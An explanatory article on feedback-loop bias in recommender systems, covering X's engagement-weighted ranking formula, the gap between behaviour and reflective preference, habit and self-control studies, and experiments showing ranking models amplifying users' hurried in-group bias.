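# Feedback-loop bias in recommender systems: when algorithms learn from behaviour that users did not intend

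## How a recommender turns logged actions into a ranking

A recommender system picks a few items for a person from a collection too large to browse, and ranks them. Video sites, music services, shops and the large social networks all use them. Most learn from behaviour, so what a person clicked, watched or replied to last week helps decide what they see today. Feedback-loop bias is the error that builds up when that behaviour is a poor guide to what the person wants and the system's picks then shape the behaviour it learns from next.

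Social media feeds are the clearest example, because companies have published parts of how they work. The simplest is a reverse-chronological feed, which uses no machine learning and shows the newest posts first from the accounts a user follows. Facebook (2021) gave the usual argument for using machine learning, which is that without it, promotional posts and acquaintances who post constantly can bury posts from the people a user is closest to. The common alternative is engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. Engagement means any reaction the system can record, such as a like, a click, a reply, a share or time spent looking.

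### One post's way through the feed

X, formerly Twitter, has made more of its ranking code public than most platforms. It released a rewritten version of the code behind its "For You" feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026) and has revised it since. The stages below come from the May version of the documentation in X's code repository (X, 2026). Most of the numbers come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code as it stood after a larger release in August.

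When a user opens the app, the system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts from two main sources. One is a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows. The other is a search across everyone else's posts. For this search, one neural network turns the user's details and past engagement into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for each post. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the posts with the highest totals become candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

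The remaining posts go to the ranking model. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model by its sister company xAI. The model takes in the user's recent actions and a candidate post, and outputs a probability for each action the user might take on that post. It scores each candidate separately, so the bus complaint gets the same probabilities regardless of the other candidates.

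A second piece of code combines those probabilities into one score for each post, adjusts the scores and sorts the posts, keeping 50. A final check removes spam, deleted posts and the like, leaving 35 to show the user.

If the bus complaint is among them, the user reacts to it, even if only by scrolling past. The system logs the reaction, adds it to the history the model uses to build this user's next feed, and also uses it as a training example. AlgoMaster, a teaching site for engineers, points out that a click model is easy to train because every impression (each time a post is shown) comes with a label of whether the user clicked. Posts that nobody was shown have no label, which causes a separate problem. In the textbook version, training penalises the model by −log *p* when the user acted and by −log(1 − *p*) when the user did not, where *p* is the probability the model gave beforehand.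 Over many impressions, the penalty is lowest when *p* matches how often similar users act on similar posts. The model therefore gets good at predicting what people do, but the penalty doesn't take into account whether they were glad they did it.

### The weighted score

The score itself is short enough to write down. For a user *u* and a post *p*,

score(*u*, *p*) = Σ *w*ₐ × P(*a* | *u*, *p*)

where *a* runs over the possible actions, P is the model's probability that this user takes that action on this post, and *w*ₐ is the weight of the action. The model learns the probabilities from the log. It does not learn the weights. People at the company set those in a configuration file, with negative weights for actions such as blocking the author.

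The scheme is older than X's current code. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes Twitter's ranking in April 2023 as a set of predictions about ten types of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering for at least two minutes. It also cites a December 2021 report that TikTok predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. Watch time is a number of seconds, not a probability, but it can still be added to the sum as expected seconds times a weight.

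Twitter's 2023 ranking weights are public. According to a list reproduced by PostEverywhere, a software vendor, a like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 75. Negative feedback counted −74, and a report to the moderators −369. *What Can We Learn from Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, relayed an early reading in which a reply was worth 27 retweets rather than 13.5. The difference may come from an edit, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* noted that Twitter had already changed the file once after releasing it.

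For most of 2026 outsiders could see the new formula but not the weights. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like") that X added the working values on 13 August. That release gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on each release, by early December X had raised the weight of a like to 0.708 and changed the weight of "not interested", a button users can press on a post, from −43.2 to −55.72.

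A worked case shows how much hangs on these choices. Take the bus complaint and a friendly photo of someone's vegetable garden, both original posts by accounts that the user follows and that do not follow back. The probabilities here are made up. For the complaint, let the model predict a 4% chance of a like, 3% of a reply and 0.2% of "not interested". For the garden, let it predict 12%, 0.4% and 0.05%. With the August weights, and leaving out every other action,

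complaint: 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 − 43.2 × 0.002 = 0.084

garden: 0.5 × 0.12 + 5 × 0.004 − 43.2 × 0.0005 = 0.058

The complaint ranks first, though the user is three times as likely to like the garden post. The table shows how the same two posts score under three sets of weights. The scores assume the plain reply weight was still 5 in December, and the 2023 row uses the general weight for negative feedback.

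| Weights | Like | Reply | Not interested | Complaint | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | −74 | 0.277 | 0.077 |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | −43.2 | 0.084 | 0.058 |
| December 2026 | 0.708 | 5 | −55.72 | 0.067 | 0.077 |

In the last row, the garden ranks first because someone changed the weights. The user's habits and the model's predictions are the same in all three rows. The weights are a human judgement about what each action is worth, even though X writes in its documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. That claim may well be true of the model's inputs.

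The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that this particular user will take the action. It doesn't count the likes or reports a post has received, though people often misread the weights that way. After the August release, some claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 (the weight of a report, without its minus sign) divided by 0.5 (the weight of a like) is 468. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that rare actions need large weights to matter at all. If the user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the copied link adds only 0.02, even though its weight is 40 times as large.

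The system then adjusts the summed scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps about 44%, and later ones keep progressively less, but never below 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The system can also raise one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place to gather data on how people react to it. When two users follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20, which increases a post's score in proportion to the predicted probability of a reply. Had the bus complaint come from such a mutual contact, its August score would have been 0.534 instead of 0.084.

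### What goes into the log

X's May documentation lists fifteen predicted actions, which differ considerably in how much effort they take. Replying and quoting require writing. Liking, reposting, sharing and following take a tap or two and usually express something. Clicking on a post, opening a profile and enlarging a photo are ways of getting a better look. Watching a video and dwelling, which means staying on a post, require no tap. The remaining four, "not interested", mute, block and report, are refusals.

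Time spent on a post is a passive signal, but it can add considerably to the post's score. The August code gives each predicted second a weight of 0.004, so fifteen seconds add 0.06, as much as the garden photo earned from its 12% chance of a like. This calculation uses the bare coefficients, and the system may rescale the seconds before adding them to the sum. People also linger on posts for many reasons, and may stop to look at a car crash without wanting to see more of them.

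Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) make this variety central to their argument in *Automating Automaticity*. Hovering for a moment before scrolling by, pressing "like" and writing a response can each involve a different amount of thought, so they conclude that these actions will differ in how closely they follow what users want. The formula can in principle account for this, because each type of action has its own weight. But two replies are logged as the same event and get the same weight, even if the user wrote one after reflection and the other in a temper.

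### The step from choosing to wanting

The whole design rests on an assumption that Agan and colleagues summarize as "what people choose is what they want." Economists call a preference inferred from a person's behaviour a revealed preference. Someone who buys the same brand of coffee every week, for example, reveals a preference for it without being asked. Engagement-based ranking applies this idea to posts, treating a reply or a long look as a sign that the user wants more of the same.

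One alternative is a stated preference, which a person reports when asked. The coffee buyer might tell a researcher that they prefer the fair-trade brand on the next shelf, but people sometimes say what they think the researcher would like to hear. A reflective preference is what a person would choose after unhurried thought, like the bedtime someone settles on when planning a sensible week. Nobody can observe it directly. For convenience, Agan and colleagues treat the slow, considered decision as the person's preference, but they concede that there is no definitive way to know what anyone truly prefers. People disagree about which kind of preference should count.

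Automatic behaviour is action taken quickly or by habit, with little deliberation, like reaching into a bowl of crisps while talking to someone. Psychologists often label it System 1, in contrast to the slow and deliberate System 2. How automatically a person behaves depends on the choice context, which includes time pressure, stakes, mood and screen layout. A behaviour-preference gap exists when the context shifts people's behaviour in a consistent direction away from what they would want on reflection.

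Platforms have good reasons to work from behaviour anyway. They can record it in enormous quantities for almost nothing, and it is current and covers users who would never fill in a form. Milli and colleagues had to recruit participants and ask them about each tweet in the top ten of two timelines. A single request to X's feed returns 35 posts, and each one the user sees yields a label without a questionnaire. X can also place a survey at position twelve in the feed, but survey answers will always be scarce compared with clicks.

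Milli and colleagues cite randomised experiments at Twitter which found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the reverse-chronological one. This seems to support the assumption that behaviour reflects preference, but time spent is itself behaviour. If behaviour can differ from preference, longer visits cannot show that the two match.

X's own engineers do not seem to trust every reply. In November 2026, X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and it says a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm from the public code that the final switch is on. X also raised the weight of "not interested" four times between August and December. Pressing it is about as close as a user comes to stating a preference inside the feed. These changes patch only cases that someone at the company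 has noticed, and everything else a user does still goes through the same sum.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that a system that optimises for predicted behaviour will favour fast, emotional reactions over considered ones, because the fast reactions are more frequent and more alike from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. Lerman offers this as a framework and does not measure the effect.

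A ranking system records actions and has to infer what users want from them, but the same action can come from either interest or irritation. A user who answers the bus complaint because the route matters to them and a user who answers because the tone was infuriating leave the same entry in the log, and both will probably see more complaints. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's feed mistook outrage for interest. Random errors of this kind would mostly cancel out over millions of users. But if haste, habit and anger push behaviour in a consistent direction, the model will only learn the error more precisely from more data, and the next day's feed will be based on it.

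## Why people choose things they do not want

Haste, habit, weak self-control and anger can each lead people to act in ways they would not want to on reflection. Researchers have measured habit and self-control more thoroughly than haste and anger.

### What pulls behaviour away from preference

People under time pressure have little chance to reconsider their choices. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) mentions a laboratory recommender in which rushing people seemed to increase their bias. Tiredness causes the same problem as haste for a system that learns from the results. The paper cites evidence that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. As far as Kleinberg and his colleagues know, developers of software that reads X-rays do not usually record how long the radiologist had been working, so diagnoses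 made by tired radiologists go into the training data alongside those made by rested ones.

Habits form when people repeat a rewarding action in the same setting until the setting alone is enough to trigger it. *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023) reports four online studies of news-sharing habits. Across the studies, 2,476 Facebook users saw headlines and chose whether to press a mock share button. They also rated their sharing habits on a seven-point scale, with items such as sharing news "without thinking". In the first study, which had 200 participants, people with strong habits shared 43% of the true headlines and 38% of the false ones, compared with 15% and 6% for people with weak habits. In the third, which used accurate headlines with a political slant, people with strong habits shared 16% of those that went against their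 own politics, compared with 3% for people with weak habits. A recommender would count each of those shares as a sign of interest.

These numbers should be read with caution. Transparent Replications' *Report #12* (2025) reanalysed the data from the second study and found that most of its percentages were a statistical model's predictions, though they read like counts. For participants with strong habits, the predictions differed from the real sharing rates by 15 to 24 percentage points. The "weak habit" figures described a person scoring 0.87 on a scale that starts at 1. The study also had no checks for people who clicked at random. Such people would share true and false headlines alike, and their habit scores would fall near the middle of the scale, which counted as high because most participants scored low. The report found many of the same faults in the first and third studies. Ceylan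 and colleagues replied that they had repeated the result many times, later with attention checks, and that changing the weak-habit score from 0.87 to 1 barely changes the predictions.

The best-known figure in "Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased" is that the 15% of participants with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30 to 40% of the false headlines shared. Even if that figure is accurate, it may partly reflect that people who share a lot of everything also share a lot of false news.

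An experiment on screen time gives firmer evidence of habit. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) had about 2,000 American adults install an Android app that recorded what was on the screen every five seconds. For three weeks, they paid a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, this group still spent 19 minutes a day less on these apps than the unpaid group over the first three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the next three.

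Self-control fails when a person plans to stop and then carries on. To measure this, Allcott and colleagues gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not override it on the spot. Setting limits was optional and unrewarded, but 78% set limits tight enough to restrict their use and kept them into the final weeks. The tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, though someone who can simply put the phone down would have little reason to do so.

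They fitted an economic model to estimate how much use comes from weak self-control overall. When planning ahead, a person values an amount of use *x* at *u*(*x*), but in the moment chooses as if it were worth *u*(*x*) + γ*x*, where γ is the strength of the temptation. Each day's use also adds to a stock of habit that increases demand the next day. Temptation alone accounts for the 22 minutes, and habit compounds this to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. Unlike the measured 16%, the 31% depends on the model, including its assumption that demand follows a straight line.

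The experiment ran with volunteers in the first months of the Covid pandemic, and its surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use. In a later policy brief on the experiment, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stressed how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. All these figures are for whole apps, so they cannot show which posts people wished they had skipped, and a ranking system would need that information.

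The evidence on anger and alarm is less direct. Lerman cites research showing that people pay more attention to negative information than to positive information and believe it more readily, probably because ignoring a threat could once have been fatal. People who are worked up also fall back on quick reactions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make a similar point, using psychologists' distinction between "hot" and "cool" states. People in a hot state choose things they would not want in a cool one, and many Twitter threads are emotionally charged. The study Stanford HAI reported, in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as interest, is consistent with this account. But none of these sources gives a figure for anger comparable to the 31% for self-control.

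### The host who refills the bowl

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party where a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without really deciding to. The host, who wants to please the guest, sees the nearly empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it. The guest finishes those too and goes home wishing they had eaten fewer. The same inference would probably have been right about a bowl of salad. The researchers give an online example on a poster about the work. The most-viewed calculus tutorial might well be the best one, but clickbait can get many views and be worth very little.

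One model of user behaviour treats each user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the post on the screen, while System 2 thinks ahead. Whenever a post appeals to System 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, knowing that System 1 may prolong the visit.

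Three numbers describe the content, and a fourth describes the user's alternatives:

- *p*, which they call moreishness, is the probability that a post appeals to System 1.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each post that System 2 still wants another.
- *v* is the average value of a post to System 2 while its interest lasts.
- *W* is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one post takes.

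A visit then has two phases. In the first, System 2 is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average, and each is worth *v* − *W*. In the second, System 2 has had enough, but the user keeps scrolling for as long as System 1 likes what it sees. This overrun lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, and each costs the user *W*. Adding the phases together gives

expected posts = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

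expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected benefit is negative, System 2 does not open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose a platform's staff want to help users and do not care about advertising. They can see how many posts people read but not how much they benefit, so they treat longer visits as a sign of happier users. In this made-up example, *W* = 1 and *v* = 2 throughout, and the current feed has *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5. The user wants ten posts and gains 10 from them, then reads one unwanted post and loses 1. The staff try two new feeds, one with posts that are harder to scroll away from and one with posts that hold the user's considered interest a little longer.

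| Feed | *p* | *q* | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
| Longer interest | 0.5 | 0.923 | 14 | 12 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Both new feeds lengthen the average visit from 11 posts to 14. One makes the user a third better off and the other a third worse off, but the staff cannot tell them apart by the length of a visit. If they pick the more moreish feed and keep making it more moreish, visits get longer until almost none of the benefit is left. At *p* = 0.95 a visit's net value to the user would be −9, so the user stops opening the app. The staff see engagement rise steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to some of a platform's heaviest users announcing that they are deleting their accounts.

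In the "more moreish" row, 4 of the 14 posts (29%) are overrun. Allcott and colleagues attribute a similar share, 31%, to self-control problems, but their figure is a share of minutes across six kinds of app, and the match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen for the table. The user in that row still gains from each visit, but less than before.

Longer visits can also go with greater benefit, even when the extra length comes partly from System 1. Suppose posts with more immediate appeal are also more valuable on reflection, so that *v* = 2 + *p*, with *q* still at 0.9. Benefit then rises from 10 at *p* = 0 to about 14.7 at *p* = 0.68, before falling to zero at *p* = 0.95, where visits are longest at nearly 30 posts. A platform would therefore benefit its users by making the feed more moreish up to *p* = 0.68, but it could not identify that point from the length of visits.

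Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations of *p*, *q* and *v* the content manifold. They prove that if the feed with the longest visits is worse for users than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per post. The second case can occur without any impulsiveness. For example, a long series of instructional videos may keep people watching when one short video would have answered their question. With *p* = 0, a feed with *q* = 0.95 and *v* = 1.2 gets 20 posts per visit and a benefit of 4, while one with *q* = 0.9 and *v* = 2 gets 10 posts and a benefit of 10.

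They also prove a more reassuring result for content that resembles salad. If *p* is never above a small number α, and every *v* is within β of some typical value *v*₀, then maximising the length of visits costs the user at most

2β × (posts per visit on the best feed) + α(*v*₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.1, β = 0.05, *v*₀ = 2 and ten posts per visit on the best feed, the loss is at most about 1.2 out of a benefit of roughly 10. Engagement is then a decent guide, but to rely on it the platform has to know that its content meets these conditions, and it cannot learn that from the length of visits.

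The model also gives a reason to put break reminders in a feed. When a feed mixes several kinds of item, its *p*, *q* and *v* are the weighted averages of theirs. A reminder can be treated as an item that has no appeal or value (*p* = 0, *v* = 0) and hardly ever satisfies anyone's interest (*q* = 0.99). If reminders replace one item in ten of the very moreish feed, visits fall from 19 items to about 15, and the benefit rises from 1 to about 4.5. In a feed that was not already moreish, the same reminders would mostly be a nuisance.

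These results are theoretical. The model treats posts as independent draws from a feed that does not change in response to the user, so it leaves out the feedback loop. It also leaves out users who act strategically to train the algorithm. It does show that good intentions are not enough, because a charity's browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed using the same behavioural data would make the same mistake.

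### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the general form of this mistake an inversion problem. It arises when the goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, that is not in the data and has to be inferred from behaviour. Their example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. It keeps milk in stock reliably. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos and had kept it in check by buying only a few small bags. The pantry gradually replaces these with large ones because it has learned what the owner will eat rather than what the owner likes.

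Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine's crew measures only the time a sound takes to return, and converts it into a distance using what physicists know about how temperature, pressure and salinity change the speed of sound in water. The two researchers think a click needs interpreting just as an echo does, but that this is easier to miss because a click's meaning seems obvious.

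The philosopher Brown (2026) points out in *Recommended Selves* that someone who skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds may like such videos, may be hate-watching, or may have stopped scrolling because their spouse started talking.

More behavioural data alone will not show whether people want what they choose. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* describes a proof by Mindermann and Armstrong that nobody can recover a person's goals from behaviour alone without knowing how rational the person is. This is true even with a complete record of how the person would respond to every possible situation, because any such record fits infinitely many pairings of a goal with a way of pursuing it. For example, someone who finishes a bowl of chips may want the chips and be good at getting what they want, or may want to eat less and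 be bad at stopping. Favouring the simplest pairing does not solve the problem.

The missing information has to come from outside the log. Search engines have had modest success with this approach. People tend to click on results near the top even when better ones are further down, and once researchers had measured this with eye-tracking, engineers could allow for it in the ranking. Adjusting the weights in a formula like X's only changes how much each recorded action counts, without adding the missing information. Kleinberg and Mullainathan admit that psychology is not yet ready to supply what recommender systems need. Psychologists can usually say that acting automatically makes a bias stronger, but engineers need to know how much stronger.

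### Which preference should count

Even a perfect inversion needs a target. Kleinberg and colleagues pick one by assumption, treating System 2's preferences as the user's "actual" ones.

Brown defends that choice with an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. People have first-order desires for things, and second-order desires about which first-order desires to have. An addict who longs to be free of a craving has both, and they conflict. On Frankfurt's view, the addict identifies with the second-order desire, so giving in to the craving is a failure to be oneself. Brown argues that feeds encourage this failure by design, because clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of second-order desires. In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen made the same point about behaviour in general. Schuster and Lazar (2024), whom Brown quotes, apply the idea to clickbait. A person may be unable to resist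 a headline about how a star of the 1990s looks now, and still have "a higher-order preference not to be so inclined".

Reflective preferences are difficult to identify because this usually means asking people, who may describe the person they would like to be. Stated intentions can be far from behaviour. In *Who shares fake news on social media?*, a study in sub-Saharan Africa, 52.1% of respondents said they would share a false article about vaccines and infertility on Facebook, but 13.8% did when given the chance moments later. That gap may have nothing to do with vanity, but it is a reason not to take answers at face value. Asking can also create the answers. Brown accepts the psychologist Paul Slovic's finding that people construct some preferences only when asked.

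In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, participants who set time limits locked themselves out of apps they would otherwise have been using, and most kept doing so for weeks. The surveys had encouraged them to set limits, so the test is imperfect. Even so, the limits are much better evidence than a survey answer that participants wanted to use the apps less.

A second objection is that impulses can express real enjoyment. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves say it would be wrong to assume that everything that appeals to System 1 leaves the user worse off. The feed with *v* = 2 + *p*, for example, appeals to System 1 without doing so. Kleinberg and Mullainathan add that practised automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar, predictable situations.

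Brown's best example weakens the case for putting reflection first. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist labelled "sapphic". A system that followed only her stated wishes would probably not have shown her the series or the playlist. Brown acknowledges this tension and suggests that recommenders tell users which groups their behaviour resembles, then ask whether they want more. Without that explanation, a user might mistake a recommendation based on their postcode for a discovery about themselves.

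Another objection is paternalism, since someone at the company would have to decide that a user's clicks do not reflect what the user wants, and for many people that would be wrong. About 42% of the participants in the screen-time experiment had no wish to change how long they spent on their phones. Josh Hawley, a US senator, proposed a law in 2019 that would have given everyone a default limit of 30 minutes of social media a day, whether or not they had a problem. People can also overuse something and still be much better off for having it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year. They compare this with estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, beyond anything they pay.

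They conclude that policy should help people follow their long-run preferences while leaving them as much freedom as possible. The limit tool did this fairly well, since each person chose the limit and could decline to set one. A feed that quietly drops clips a user keeps watching gives the user no such choice, even when it correctly guesses that the user does not want them.

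## How a ranking model learns automatic choices and enlarges them

A ranking model learns from many people at once, and it can end up more biased than they are. Agan and colleagues worked out how this could happen with one automatic tendency, favouring people like oneself. They call people who share a trait with the user, such as race or religion, the own-group, and everyone else the out-group.

Stereotypes and gut reactions work quickly, so people tend to show more prejudice in snap decisions than in slow ones. The researchers focus on the extra prejudice that haste adds, because users may not want it and its size depends on the choice context. They do not assume that slow decisions are free of prejudice. Their main prediction is therefore that a model will favour the user's own group more when trained on hurried choices than when trained on unhurried ones.

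### A formula for hurried choices

In their account, the probability that a user chooses an item is

P(choose) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*(1 − *b* × *g*)))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Here *u* is the item's value to the user, and *g* is 1 for out-group content and 0 for own-group content. The bias *b* is never negative and is larger in fast contexts than in slow ones.

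Two posts, one from each group, have the same value, *u* = 1. The user chooses the own-group post 73% of the time, in a hurry or not. If *b* is 0.1 when the user is calm and 0.4 in a hurry, the user chooses the out-group post 71% of the time when calm and 65% in a hurry. The hurried choices therefore leave a gap of more than eight percentage points in the log between posts that the user values equally. Any prejudice the user would hold on reflection is already in *u*, so a ranking by *u* would contain that prejudice but not the part due to haste.

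The formula penalises out-group items only when *u* is positive, which is a flaw because people pass over most of what they see. At *u* = 0 both posts have a 50% chance. Below zero, *b* raises the out-group post's chance towards 50%, so at *u* = −1 the own-group post has a 27% chance and the out-group post, with *b* = 0.4, has 35%. Participants in the experiments described below chose 19% of the films they saw in one study and 13% in another, which corresponds to values of *u* around −1.5 and −1.9. At those values, the formula taken literally predicts that haste would have made people more likely to choose the out-group films.

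Subtracting the penalty, by replacing *u*(1 − *b* × *g*) with *u* − *b* × *g*, would solve the problem. If an own-group item had a 19% chance, an equivalent out-group item would then have a 17.5% chance when *b* = 0.1 and a 13.6% chance when *b* = 0.4. The rest of the argument would still hold, because it depends only on haste lowering the out-group's chances.

The researchers then compare rankings. The paper's sign convention is confusing, because it numbers the top place 1 and subtracts in an order that makes favouritism negative. It is easier to use the size of the own-group advantage, meaning how many places higher own-group items stand on average. In those terms, they expect the following:

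- The advantage is smallest in a ranking by value, larger in a ranking by slow choices, and largest in a ranking by fast choices.
- It is larger for a model trained on fast choices than for one trained on slow choices.
- It is larger for a model trained on people's choices than in a ranking by the choices themselves.

The first two follow more or less directly from *b*. The last is less obvious, since one might expect a model that predicts perfectly to copy the bias in its data without adding to it.

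### Why a model can be more biased than its data

A model has no record of reactions to a new post, so it scores the post by the average for similar ones. Suppose two users in ten choose out-group posts 10% of the time and own-group posts 20% of the time, while the other eight choose both at 20%. A model that pools all ten learns a rate of 18% for out-group posts and 20% for own-group posts. It will then rank an own-group post above an otherwise identical out-group post for everybody, including the eight users who showed no bias.

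The same thing happens across posts. If people avoid out-group posts only when they are about politics, and the model has no input for a post's topic, it will also rank out-group posts about gardening lower. A model like X's, which uses each user's past actions, could in principle learn which users hold the bias and lower out-group posts only for them, though it may not do this well in practice.

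Averaging also removes differences between posts that are not captured in the model's data. Agan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which own-group posts have an average click rate of 51% and out-group posts 50%. Individual posts vary around those averages. Factors in the model's data produce a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1 percentage point, and factors missing from the data, such as how funny a post is, produce one of 5 points. A ranking by true click rates would put a random own-group post above a random out-group post about 56% of the time, because the missing factors mostly obscure the one-point gap. A ranking by the best available predictions would do so 76% of the time, because the predictions keep the one-point gap but leave out the variation from the missing factors.

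Finally, ranking posts by click probability preserves their order but not the size of the gaps between them. If two groups of posts looked identical to the model except for a slightly higher click rate for own-group posts, every own-group post would rank above every out-group post. In a list of 42 posts split evenly between the groups, the average own-group post would rank 21 places above the average out-group post, whether the gap in click rate was ten percentage points or a tenth of a point.

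Researchers have found a related effect, called bias amplification, in classifiers, which sort items into categories. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves that when the data barely separate two nearly balanced labels, even the best possible classifier can predict one of them almost every time. Similarly, someone guessing the flips of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time will be right most often by always guessing heads.

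In controlled tests, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that models amplified bias mainly when they could recognise group membership more easily than what they were meant to predict. That condition seems likely to hold in a feed, where a name or photo often reveals the group but clicks are hard to predict. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) describes the mechanism as still only partly understood.

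### The film experiments

Before studying Facebook, Agan and colleagues ran laboratory experiments, where they could control how rushed people felt and knew exactly how the ranking model worked. Participants chose four films from a list of 42. They saw three at a time, each with a recommender's name ("Amanda A. recommends..."), and could load more or open the full review. Afterwards they received a link to watch one of their chosen films, and 72% clicked it.

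The reviews were real, but the researchers assigned the names at random. They took names that signal race and gender from earlier studies of discrimination, including in hiring. Random assignment made own-group and out-group films equally good on average, so a consistent difference in how often people chose them must come from the names.

The researchers also randomly assigned people to a rushed or an unrushed condition. The rushed group had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The unrushed group had 15 minutes, an assurance that this was plenty, and a calmer clock. In the first experiment, the rushed participants took 3.8 minutes on average and the others took 5.7. The groups may have differed more in how they felt than in how long they took, and one rushed participant called the timer "kind of scary".

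The first experiment had 981 participants, recruited to match the racial make-up of the United States. The second had 753, all of them white men so that the groups would be easier to define. In both, the own-group was anyone who shared the participant's race or gender. A white man's out-group was therefore only women with names that signal another race, and these women recommended about 15% of the films the men saw.

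The researchers then trained a separate model for each condition on the choices of 70% of its participants. Each model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Both models ranked films for the same remaining participants, so any differences between the two rankings had to come from the models.

When rushed, people in the general sample were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its recommender was from their own group. When unrushed, they were 1.4 points more likely. As the theory predicts, the model trained on rushed choices also favoured own-group films more, placing them 2.7 slots higher than out-group ones, compared with about 1 slot higher for the model trained on unrushed choices.

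Among the white men, the own-group advantage was 0.5 points when they were rushed and 0.8 points when they were not. Neither figure was statistically significant, and rushing did not increase the advantage. But the models again favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 slots after training on rushed choices and 1.9 slots after training on unrushed ones.

The researchers used regressions to test the differences between conditions, and the table gives the results. The regression estimate of the unrushed advantage in the general sample is 0.9 points, but the paper's text gives 1.4. The brackets contain standard errors, which indicate how much an estimate might vary by chance. A difference of about two standard errors is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

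| Own-group advantage | Rushed | Unrushed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sample, people's choices | 3.0 points | 0.9 points | 2.1 (1.0) |
| General sample, models' rankings | 2.7 slots | 1.0 slots | 1.7 (0.5) |
| White men, people's choices | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | −0.3 (1.2) |
| White men, models' rankings | 3.3 slots | 1.9 slots | 1.4 (0.6) |

The regressions also suggest that haste in the general sample mainly made people less likely to choose out-group films. The rate at which people chose these films fell from 18.2% to 16.4%, while the rate for own-group films barely changed, from 19.1% to 19.4%.

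### A gap in the models without a gap in the people

The general sample supports the idea that haste leads to biased choices, which lead to a more biased model, though the effect of haste on people's choices is only just statistically significant. Those choices could come from a sensible shortcut as well as from prejudice. The researchers point out that tastes in film differ by race and gender, so a recommender's name may be a useful hint about whether the participant will enjoy the film. They answer that a useful hint should have mattered to unrushed people too, but someone with no time to read the reviews has more reason to rely on it.

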